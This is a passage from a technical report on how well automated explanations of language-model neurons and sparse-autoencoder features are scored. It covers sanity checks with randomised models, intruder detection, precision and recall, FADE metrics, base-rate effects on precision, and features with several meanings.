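| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
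| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall and balanced accuracy hardly penalize an explanation that is too broad, and precision doesn't penalize one that is too narrow. Only five of the 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues tested passed the checks for both problems: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve.

Correlation passes the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues only if researchers compute it on a representative sample. It fails on a mix of top-activating and random passages, which Bills and colleagues and Transluce used to compute their simulation scores. AUROC, a common way to report detection and fuzzing results, also fails. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient, so the five metrics that passed could still have other faults.

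Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, damaged the model under study rather than the explanations. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, and another randomised those too. They also used the models' weights from before training. They trained SAEs on all of these versions and had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each SAE and score the explanations, mostly with fuzzing.

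For comparison, they also ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so the same word got a different vector each time it appeared. The features in this version should be impossible to explain, and their scores were close to chance. The scorer was therefore probably not just relying on clues in the marks, because the same clues would have raised these scores too.

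On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was larger on small models, such as the 70-million-parameter one, where the randomised versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues note that this fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier result, in which automatic scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random network can't have learned anything about language, but it still handles the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE trained on it can therefore find features that fire on one particular word, and "the word *round*" is an easy explanation to write and test. The high scores correctly reflect that these explanations describe when the features fire, but they don't show that the model has learned the features or uses them.

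To look for a difference that the scores miss, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature fires on, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) × log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, in the passages used to explain it. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires on only one word has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features respond to more abstract patterns. In the randomised models it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, though, because the version with random token vectors had high entropy throughout.

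Heap and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why features from random networks are so easy to explain. Text may already consist of many rare concepts that a random network largely preserves, or the network itself may add this kind of structure. They used small artificial examples to show that both are plausible, but didn't determine which is responsible.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE instead. The researchers fixed either the weights that compute the activations f(x) or the directions d at random values, and trained the rest. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the model's own activations, the model predicted text only modestly worse than with a fully trained SAE. When the researchers used five features to identify a labelled concept, the partly random SAEs scored 3–8% lower than the fully trained ones. A version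 whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting values reconstructed the activations about as well as a fully trained SAE, and sometimes better.

Researchers often cite these scores as evidence that an SAE has found real features, though they aren't scores for explanations. Chanin's random SAE scored not far below a trained one on detection, which also suggests that a high score alone is weak evidence of real features. To show that a trained SAE has found real features, researchers need to report a random SAE's score alongside its own.

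### Bad features, bad explanations and bad scorers

A low score can mean that the feature has no pattern, that the explainer missed the pattern, or that the scorer misapplied a good explanation. One way to tell these apart is to test the feature without an explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, do this with a task called intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five 32-token passages and tries to pick the intruder, the only one on which the feature doesn't fire. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's range of strengths, and marks show where the feature fires in them. The intruder is a passage on which other features fire, with marks on randomly chosen tokens. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

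Paulo and Belrose did the task by hand for 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other passages were among those where the feature fired most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Comparing this result with a detection score helps locate the fault. If people can find the intruder but the explanation scores badly, the feature has a pattern and either the explainer or the scorer is at fault. If people can't find it, the feature may have no pattern, or its pattern may depend on text outside the 32 tokens. If people find the intruder and the language model doesn't, that suggests the model isn't good enough to act as a judge. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, barely above chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better. Its scores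 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores, though it usually rated features as less interpretable than people did.

The human judges were the paper's authors, who know what SAE features tend to look like. The random marks on the intruder may also help give it away. If four passages have marks on nouns and the fifth has one on "of", a person can pick the fifth without knowing what the feature means.

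Paulo and Belrose also used the task to see whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. In this version the feature fires on all five passages, but on one it fires more strongly or more weakly than on the others. If the kind of text did not vary with strength, accuracy would stay near 20%. Llama 3.1 70B found the weakest example among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time. Text on which a feature fires strongly therefore often differs from text on which it fires weakly, and a single sentence may not describe both.

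Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that takes much less compute. It uses a small embedding model to check whether the passages where a feature fires resemble one another more than they resemble other passages. Its scores were mostly close to chance and correlated with the human scores at only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose think this is because the embedding depends on the passage as a whole and very little on the marked tokens.

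More recent judges come closer to human performance. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, compared GPT-5-mini with three people on 30 features from Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, the people read 15 passages on which it fires, wrote their own explanation, and predicted which of 15 new passages it would fire on. GPT-5-mini did the same prediction task using an explanation written by a language model. Its predictions matched the people's 97.3% of the time.

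The match rate alone may overstate how good the judge is, because many passages have nothing to do with the feature and are easy to reject. It is more informative alongside the judge's accuracy. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was about 0.92 on the two kinds of SAE that the 30 features came from, so it was wrong on about 8% of passages. If the 30 features were typical, it disagreed with people on only 2.7% of passages, so people gave the same wrong answer on at least 5%. Most of the errors therefore probably came from the features, or from the passages used to explain them, and not from the judge.

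Agreement on the scores of individual features was weaker. GPT-5-mini's scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with those of the three human annotators, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86. When Jin and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5 as the judge, the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the kind of SAE. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studied image models, also found in a user study that an automated interpretability score reflects how good people think the explanations are. Other standard measures of SAE interpretability did not correlate with that score, or with one another.

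Even if the judges are good at applying an explanation, a score may not be a reliable guide to which features have a pattern. In *DECODE*, Kim and colleagues had three interpretability experts sort all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B into five categories. In about two hours, each expert assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest.

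| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No clear pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Explanation misses a word or spelling pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Explanation misses a topic or context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three experts attributed most of the failures to the features. If they are right, better prompts for the explainer would help with only a small share, and researchers would have to train a better SAE to fix the rest. The experts disagreed much more about what the explanations had missed. Kim and colleagues also warn that features with several meanings may need their own category, so some features listed as having no clear pattern may have two or three.

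Scoring features one at a time cannot reveal an arbitrary split between them. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a separate feature. Each explanation could be accurate even though the division makes no sense, and the expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two features.

To check the labels, one author and Claude Opus 4.8 independently labelled 233 features that the experts had examined. The author then chose a final label for each. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with these final labels by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. A rule that used only automatic measures, including the three explanation scores, reached 0.36. Individual experts reached 0.37 to 0.41 when the classifier's labels were included, and 0.60 to 0.65 on the features they had labelled by hand.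 The three experts combined reached 0.62.

The rule's most serious error was to label 58% of the features with no clear pattern as well explained. It correctly identified only 10% of these features, while the experts identified between 67% and 87%. A lenient cut-off may be part of the problem, because the rule accepted an average score of 0.35 or more, although chance is 0.5 on each of the three scores. The final labels also reflect one author's view of what counts as a pattern, and the experts differed mainly in how strict they were about this. One expert ignored the scores, another said they had little influence, and the third looked at them to confirm judgments but never changed one as a result.

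## Precision and recall of published explanations

Most published scores don't show whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow. In 2023, Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall separately for some of the explanations OpenAI had just released.

### GPT-4's explanations in 2023

The sample of 300 neurons was drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8, so it favours GPT-4.

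For each neuron they built two sets of test sentences, the first of which tests precision. For this set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence using each one. For the explanation "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", its list included "grateful", "crucial" and "ignore".

The second set tests recall. Huang and colleagues searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fires, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the words there fit the explanation. For the explanation "color-related words", GPT-3.5 accepted five of the 20 words listed, including "green" and "silver", and rejected the others, including "phoenix", "north" and "grandchildren". If the neuron fired on all 20, the explanation's recall on that list is 0.25.

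More than 95% of the sentences were valid when checked by hand. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it reads tokens, not letters, so a short program was used instead for explanations about spelling. Sentences were also dropped if it was unclear whether a word fitted.

The explanations averaged 0.64 in precision, 0.50 in recall and 0.56 in F1. The neurons did not fire on about a third of the text that the explanations described, and the explanations left out about half of the text on which the neurons fired. Pairing the explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.00, so the explanations did contain information about their own neurons.

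The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, partly because every explanation in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range makes any correlation hard to see. Across all 307,200 neurons, higher simulation scores may well go with higher F1. But among the neurons that OpenAI counted as well explained, a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate explanation. Being slightly too broad rarely lowers an explanation's simulation score (see the section on simulation).

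Three of the failures show what the errors look like:

- The explanation "years, specifically four-digit years" was right about "1959" in a sentence about Castro taking power in Cuba. But the neuron stayed silent on "2003" in another sentence, and it fired in a sentence about revamping a website.
- A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on". The days it missed did not come after "on". The preceding word therefore seems to matter, and the explanation leaves it out.
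- For "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations were about as high for the large changes as for the small ones.

In a review of 100 explanations that had missed some of a neuron's firing, at least six were for neurons that also fired on the opposite of what the explanation described. In most of the other cases, the neuron also fired on text that was unrelated to the explanation but had a pattern of its own.

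Precision was higher for explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, which leaves less room for interpretation (0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest). More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which can be vague. For example, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food. If it does, the explanation will match more of the text on which the neuron fires, which raises recall, but also more text on which it doesn't, which lowers precision.

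Huang and colleagues also tested whether several neurons with similar explanations track a concept better than one does. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, to recognise text that fits the explanation. With 16 such neurons, F1 rose to 0.73. But 16 neurons chosen at random reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from using more neurons, regardless of their explanations.

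All of these figures are for explanations that the 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They don't measure how well current models explain SAE features.

### FADE's four measures

More recent work has tried to separate the kinds of error in explanations of both neurons and SAE features. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives each explanation four scores, using GPT-4o mini to write and judge the test texts.

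Clarity measures whether someone could use the explanation to write text that makes the feature fire. GPT-4o mini writes texts that fit the explanation, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary sentences. If P is the probability that a written text has a higher activation than an ordinary one, then

clarity = |2P − 1|

Clarity is |2P − 1|, where P is an AUROC, so it rescales the AUROC to put chance at 0. A P of 0.9 gives a clarity of 0.8. Because of the absolute value, a neuron can also score high if its activation is unusually low when the concept is present.

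Responsiveness uses the same formula on real text. The researchers sample 500 sentences, 50 from those with the highest activations and the rest from across the lower range. GPT-4o mini rates each one 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept in the explanation. The researchers drop the sentences rated 1 and compare activations on those rated 2 with activations on those rated 0. If fewer than 15 sentences express the concept, they sample 500 more.

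Purity takes the same rated sentences and asks whether the concept accounts for the strongest activations. The researchers rank the sentences by activation and compute the average precision,

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the top j sentences that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all the sentences expressing it that are in the top j. If two sentences express the concept and they rank first and third, the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83.

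FADE's formula uses the feature's activation to predict the concept, whereas this report uses the explanation to predict the activation. Low purity means that the feature fires strongly on text that the explanation doesn't cover, which this report calls low recall. Clarity is closer to precision, because it starts from text that fits the explanation.

Faithfulness is an intervention score. The researchers multiply the feature's value by factors between −50 and 50 while the model continues 50 different texts, and GPT-4o mini judges how often the concept appears. If R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R is the highest share at any factor, then

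faithfulness = (R − R₀) ÷ (1 − R₀)

with a minimum of 0. If the concept appears in 2% of continuations at zero and 20% at the best factor, the score is 0.18 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.18. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that this misses features that suppress a concept, and that they don't check whether the altered text is still grammatical.

### A high simulation score with almost no purity

One neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows why a single score can mislead. Transluce's explanation describes names such as "Bryson", "Bryony" and "Brianna", and has a simulation score of 0.77. It also does well on clarity and responsiveness, because the neuron does fire on such names. But the explanation's purity is close to zero, because the neuron also fires on the word "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in computer code, which the explanation doesn't mention.

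Responsiveness can be high when purity is near zero, even though both come from the same rated sentences, because average precision depends on how rare the concept is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sentences mention such names and that they rank 91st to 100th by activation. Each of them ranks above 900 of the 990 other sentences, so P is 0.91 and responsiveness is 0.82. But the average precision is only 0.06, because none of the top 90 sentences mention such names.

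Puri and colleagues wrote their own explanation of this neuron, "Presence and significance of the word 'is'". It had lower clarity and responsiveness but much higher purity. It is still incomplete because it leaves out the names.

Puri and colleagues compared a random sample of Transluce's explanations with the tenth of that sample that had the highest simulation scores. The high-scoring explanations were only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own explanations did better than Transluce's on purity and responsiveness overall. But the comparison favours their explanations, because they used FADE's results to improve their prompts and took the text for writing and testing explanations from the same collection. Transluce wrote its explanations from chat logs and web pages.

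### SAE features and too-broad explanations

In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, explanations of neurons averaged 0.67 on clarity and 0.61 on purity, while explanations of features from an SAE with about 16,000 features averaged 0.57 and 0.69. The SAE features fired on fewer unrelated things, but they were harder to describe precisely enough to make them fire on purpose.

One SAE feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was "belt", and most sentences about belts don't make it fire. Another feature's explanation describes the token "self" in object-oriented programming, but the feature fires on only some instances of "self". In an SAE with about 65,000 features, average clarity fell to 0.46, probably because small errors in a description matter more when the feature is narrower.

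Some errors come from the text given to the explainer. Puri and colleagues split their text into single sentences, which removed the line breaks. Features that fire on line breaks therefore never fired in their data, and the explainer wrote incorrect explanations for them based on unrelated sentences.

The passages given to the explainer also determine which kind of error it makes. Explanations based only on the strongest firing miss more of the weak firing, but Paulo and colleagues found that they are better at ruling out passages where the feature doesn't fire. One feature fires on "buffer" in the sense of a barrier, but also on "buff" and "Buffy". An explanation based on the strongest examples covered only the barrier sense and had a detection score of 0.74, while one based on the whole range of strengths covered all three and scored 0.93. The strongest examples worked better for a feature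 about food and leftovers. The explanation based on them identified the food and scored 0.89, while the one based on the whole range was a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

### Newer figures, and which of them can be compared

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports F1 scores for features in transcoders, a newer kind of network that resembles an SAE but predicts the output of one of the model's feed-forward layers from that layer's input. A feature in an ordinary, or continuous, transcoder can fire weakly or strongly. In their binary version it is either 0 or 1, which the researchers hoped would remove the weak firing that explanations describe badly.

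The test for each explanation used 50 passages where the feature fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't. On SmolLM2 1.7B, binary features had higher F1 scores than continuous ones on both detection and fuzzing, but these results come from a single training run. On a balanced test like this, a scorer that answered "yes" to every passage would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, the same F1 that the continuous features averaged on detection.

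Averages that count every feature equally can hide poor explanations of the features that fire most often. Binary transcoders had more features than continuous ones that fire on a very large share of tokens, in one case more than half, and these were hard to explain. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fires, the binary features' lead on detection in SmolLM2 1.7B shrank from 0.17 to 0.03. On the smaller SmolLM2 135M, weighting often put them behind the continuous features. The researchers don't recommend binary transcoders for most purposes.

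Even perfect scores didn't guarantee a correct explanation. Quirke and colleagues picked a feature whose explanation, about the verb "search" and its variants, had perfect detection and fuzzing scores. The feature fired on such words, but the same passages contained other instances on which it didn't fire, such as "Search" in the book title *God in Search of Man*. The test's random passages on which the feature didn't fire had not included any of these words.

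He and colleagues report generative accuracy, a measure close to precision. A language model writes texts from the explanation, and the score reflects how often those texts trigger the feature. Scores for their own SAEExplainer ranged from 27% to 58% across six combinations of model and layer, and scores for GPT-5's explanations on Neuronpedia ranged from 19% to 54%. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 described it as firing on third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence written to fit that explanation, with "checks", "signs" and "sends", didn't trigger the feature.

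The table puts these results next to the 2023 ones. The column on balance gives the make-up of the test items.

| Study | Model and feature type | Explainer | Test | Balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8 | GPT-4 (2023) | Written sentences and real text | One set that fits the explanation, one on which the neuron fires | Precision 0.64, recall 0.50, F1 0.56 |
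| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, SAE features | Llama 3.1 70B | Detection; fuzzing | 50% firing | Median accuracy 0.74; 0.76 |
| Quirke and colleagues | SmolLM2 1.7B, continuous transcoder features | Llama 3.1 | Detection; fuzzing | 50% firing | Mean F1 0.67; 0.78 |
| Quirke and colleagues | SmolLM2 1.7B, binary transcoder features | Llama 3.1 | Detection; fuzzing | 50% firing | Mean F1 0.84; 0.88 |
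| Puri and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, SAE features | GPT-4o | FADE | Varies by feature | Clarity 0.61, responsiveness 0.80, purity 0.73 |
| He and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B, SAE features | SAEExplainer | Generative accuracy | All texts written to fit the explanation | 27–58% |
| He and colleagues | The same | GPT-5 | Generative accuracy | All texts written to fit the explanation | 19–54% |

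Only figures from the same study and the same test can be compared directly. That covers binary against continuous transcoders, and SAEExplainer against GPT-5.

We can't directly compare the detection results of Paulo and colleagues with those of Quirke and colleagues, because one reports accuracy and the other F1. Although both tests used half firing and half silent examples, converting between the two measures requires separate counts for each half. For example, the broad and narrow explanations in the section on detection both had an accuracy of 0.74, but the broad one had an F1 of 0.79 and the narrow one had an F1 of 0.67.

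The precision of 0.64 from 2023 and the generative accuracies below 60% from 2026 don't show that explanations have got worse. Both figures describe how often a feature fires on text that fits its explanation, but the 2023 sample contained only neurons with very high simulation scores. SAE features also tend to be narrower than neurons, so it is easier to write a text that comes close but doesn't trigger them. The criterion for triggering a feature can differ too. FADE's purity of 0.73 isn't comparable with either figure, because it measures something closer to recall.

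### Precision when a feature rarely fires

Tests with equal numbers of firing and silent passages make precision look much higher than it would be on ordinary text. Let p be the share of passages on which the feature fires, R the recall, and F the false-positive rate, which is the share of silent passages that the scorer wrongly expects to make the feature fire. Then

precision = pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)F)

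Suppose the recall R is 0.80 and the false positive rate F is 0.10. On a test with 1,000 passages where the feature fires and 1,000 where it doesn't, the scorer picks out 800 of the first group and 100 of the second, so the precision is 800 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.89.

Now suppose the feature fires on one passage in a thousand. In a million passages, it fires on 1,000, and the scorer finds 800 of them. The scorer also picks out 10% of the other 999,000, which is 99,900 false positives. The precision is 800 ÷ 100,700, or about 0.008. Most SAE features fire even more rarely than one passage in a thousand.

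If a feature fires on about one passage in 1,000 and the scorer's recall is 0.80, the scorer can wrongly pick only about one silent passage in 1,250 to reach a precision of 0.5. The usual tests are far too small to confirm a false-positive rate that low. A scorer that makes no mistakes on 100 random silent passages could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 3%, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of making none. With a 3% false-positive rate and the same recall, its precision on real text would be about 0.03.

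The false-positive rate in this calculation has to come from random passages, because those represent ordinary text. Hard negatives help show where an explanation fails, but they are much rarer in real text than in the test. Some of the false positives may also occur because the scorer misapplies a good explanation.

Huang and colleagues started from text that fits the explanation and checked whether the neuron fired. The rarity of the feature doesn't distort the result, because unrelated passages on which the neuron is silent never enter the calculation. But GPT-3.5 wrote the text, and its sentences may differ from real text in how, and how often, they use the words.

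This matters to anyone who uses an explanation to search or monitor real text. Someone who relied on the explanation in the example to predict where the feature fires would be wrong more than 99% of the time. In monitoring, people are more likely to watch the feature and assume that the concept in its explanation is present whenever it fires. The same arithmetic applies. Suppose that a concept occurs in one passage in 100,000, and that the feature fires on all of those passages and on only 0.1% of the others. Only about 1% of the alerts would be real.

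Rarity matters less for comparing explanations of the same feature. The formula can be rewritten as

precision = 1 ÷ (1 + (F ÷ R) × (1 − p) ÷ p)

so at any value of p, the explanation with the lower ratio of F to R has the higher precision. A balanced test therefore puts two explanations in the right order for precision, even though the figures themselves are far too high. F1 doesn't have this property, as the table shows for a broad explanation and a narrow one.

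| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Precision, feature fires on half of passages | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Precision, feature fires on one in 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| F1, feature fires on half of passages | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| F1, feature fires on one in 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.087 |

The broad explanation has the higher F1 on the balanced test because it matches more of the passages where the feature fires, and its false positives lower the score only slightly. On text where the feature is rare, the narrow explanation's F1 is more than five times the broad one's. Researchers who use F1 on a balanced test to choose between explanations will therefore tend to pick ones that are too broad for real text.

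## Explanations that miss a feature's other meanings

An explanation is most likely to leave out the meanings that activate a feature less strongly than its other meanings do.

### How a second meaning gets lost

In the 2023 procedure, the explainer reads a few of the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and nearly all the firing passages in the test are also ones on which it fires strongly. A second meaning that makes the feature fire more weakly is usually missing from both sets, so the explainer misses it and the test doesn't reveal the error. Drawing the two sets from separate articles doesn't help if both still come from the passages on which the feature fires most strongly.

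Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 passages, 700 of kind A and 300 of kind B, and fires more strongly on every A passage than on any B passage. An explainer shown only the strongest passages writes "A". Suppose a scorer given this explanation predicts firing on every A passage, no B passages, and 5% of the passages where the feature is silent. If the firing passages in the test are all from the top of the range, and so all of kind A, recall is 1.00 and balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.975. If they are drawn evenly from all 1,000, recall falls to 0.70 and balanced accuracy to (0.70 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.825.

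The table adds two other explanations. "A or B" covers both kinds but describes more text, so suppose it also matches 10% of the silent passages. The third is so vague that it matches A, B and 40% of the silent passages.

| | "A" | "A or B" | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Recall, strongest passages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy, strongest passages | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
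| Recall, all firing passages | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy, all firing passages | 0.825 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The incomplete explanation ranks first in the test on the strongest passages, so a researcher who generates many candidates and keeps the one that scores best on such a test will tend to throw away the complete one. This may partly explain why Puri and colleagues found that the Transluce explanations with the highest simulation scores did worse than average on purity.

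On the test that uses all firing passages, "A or B" scores highest, but "A" scores only slightly higher than the vague explanation. An explanation that matches every firing passage scores higher than "A" if it matches fewer than 35% of the silent passages, because at 35% its score is (1.00 + 0.65) ÷ 2 = 0.825, the same as the score for "A".

How much the omission matters depends on how much weight we give to weak activations. If the feature's activation averages 10 on A passages and 2 on B passages, the explanation "A" misses 30% of the passages where the feature fires but only about 8% of its total activation (600 of 7,600 units).

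### Which examples the explainer reads

Sampling the explainer's examples at random, or evenly from every level of strength, solves the problem in this case, because about twelve of forty examples would then be of kind B.

Random sampling works much less well when the second meaning, B, is rare. If B makes up only 2% of the firing passages, forty random examples include at least one B passage 55% of the time and at least three only 5% of the time. An explainer may well dismiss a single B passage as noise. Drawing four examples from each tenth of the activation range raises the chance of getting at least one only to about 60%, even if the B passages are the weakest of all. The test is also unlikely to reveal the omission. Among 100 firing passages, about two would be B passages, so leaving B out would lower balanced accuracy by about 0.01, which is roughly how much the score varies by chance.

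A wider sample can also make the explanation worse. When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer examples from the whole range of strengths, it found all three senses of the "buffer" feature but described the feature about food and leftovers only in terms of prepositions and articles. An explainer that gets a mixture of strong and weak examples can name each kind or look for something they all share. Almost any forty passages of English share prepositions and articles, so looking for something shared easily leads to a vague explanation like the one in the table.

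The explanation also depends on the corpus, because the corpus determines which of a feature's meanings produces the strongest firing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons, citing a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues which found that explanations change with the dataset. Suppose a feature fires on both A, a pattern in computer code, and B, a pattern in news reports. A corpus of news contains no examples of A, so the passages where the feature fires most strongly are all of kind B, and the explainer writes "B". On a corpus of code, it writes "A". Each explanation will do well in a test on its own corpus.

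Testing an explanation on a second corpus would reveal meanings it missed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that scores change between corpora, and meanings that appear only in some kinds of text, such as code, may account for part of that change.

### A complete explanation of a feature with two meanings

Adding the missing meaning to the explanation restores its recall, but the feature still has two meanings. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. The explanation "mentions of Socrates or of Los Angeles" could score as well as a perfect explanation of a feature that fires on Socrates alone, because the scorer only has to decide whether each passage fits. An explanation that lists every trigger can get a high score however unrelated the triggers are. The score is evidence that the explanation describes when the feature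 fires, but it can't show that the feature has a single meaning.

Zhang and Wang argue that researchers need this second property when they use SAE features to account for a model's output. Ideally, each feature would be an "atomic interpretable unit" that stands for one concept, and no two features would stand for the same one. If two concepts share a feature, we can't tell from its firing which of them was present. Zhang and Wang treat explanation scores as evidence about this property, but the scores depend on the text, the explainer, the judge and how finely the researchers divide concepts.

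They also propose a different test. A language model reads the explanation and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's range, and ranks the passages by how strongly it expects the feature to fire. The score is the share of these sets that the model ranks in exactly the right order, so guessing would score about 17%. To check the test, they took 80 artificial features and compared the correct explanation of each with one that swapped strong and medium activations. The ranking test gave the correct explanation a higher score for all 80 features. Asking for activation levels, as in simulation, did so for 67. Yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22, because the swapped explanation still correctly describes where the feature fires.

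The ranking test can still miss a weaker second meaning. If the three parts of the range are thirds of the 1,000 passages in the constructed case, the top two thirds contain only A passages, while 300 of the roughly 333 in the bottom third are B passages. A judge given the explanation "A" will correctly put the B passage last and guess the order of the other two. A judge given "strongly on A and weakly on B" will do the same, so both explanations get the same score. The test works better when the two meanings make the feature fire about equally strongly, because a B passage will then often be the strongest of the three, and a judge who knows only about A will rank it last.

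Zhang and Wang applied the test to more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs and grouped the features by dominance, the average share of an input's total activation that comes from a feature. The ten features that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median SAE, and for over 30% in some. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest.

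That gap is small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it. It was 5.9 points for the BatchTopK SAE design and 5.1 points for TopK, but in the Gated and JumpReLU designs the dominant features scored slightly higher than the rest. A lower score also doesn't prove that a feature has several meanings, because the explainer may have missed its only meaning or the judge may have misjudged the strengths.

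Two further checks make polysemanticity a more likely cause. On 28 SAEs, Zhang and Wang asked for longer explanations, which have more room to list triggers, and the dominant features still did worse. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, which let them check whether a feature's firing fell within a single concept without using an explanation. The dominant features did worse overall on this check too. Errors in explaining these features matter most because the features account for the largest share of what an SAE represents.

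### One explanation for each meaning

Researchers can sort the firing passages into groups and explain each group separately, instead of asking for one sentence that covers everything. *NeuronScope* does this for neurons. A language model first breaks a neuron's behaviour down into simple conditions, each of which a test could prove wrong. An embedding model turns the conditions into lists of numbers, and a clustering algorithm uses these to group conditions with similar meanings. Each group is then explained separately. One neuron might have a group for causation in context and another for the use of prepositions.

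*NeuronScope* reports an average score of 0.453 and an average of 5.05 groups per neuron for layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B when it leaves out the step that refines the explanations. Five groups aren't necessarily five unrelated meanings, because the number depends on how finely the algorithm divides the conditions. Someone else might treat causation and prepositions as two uses of one pattern. Adding explanations also tends to raise recall, whether or not the extra ones are informative. A separate explanation for every passage would give perfect recall without explaining anything, so a score for a set of explanations is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the set.

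Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, trace which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later neurons use its output, then cluster these connections into what they call modes. Two passages that look unrelated can make the neuron fire in the same mode if the model handles both with the same kind of computation.

In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. One neuron, however, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The explanation "Colorado" would describe most of what this neuron does, but anyone who relied on it would misinterpret the neuron's firing on a passage about a tornado.

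### How many neurons have one main meaning?

Most researchers have assumed since about 2020 that neurons in language models tend to be polysemantic, and many turned to SAEs for that reason. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged this assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that neurons were mostly interpretable all along and that poor tools and explanations had made them look less so. Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

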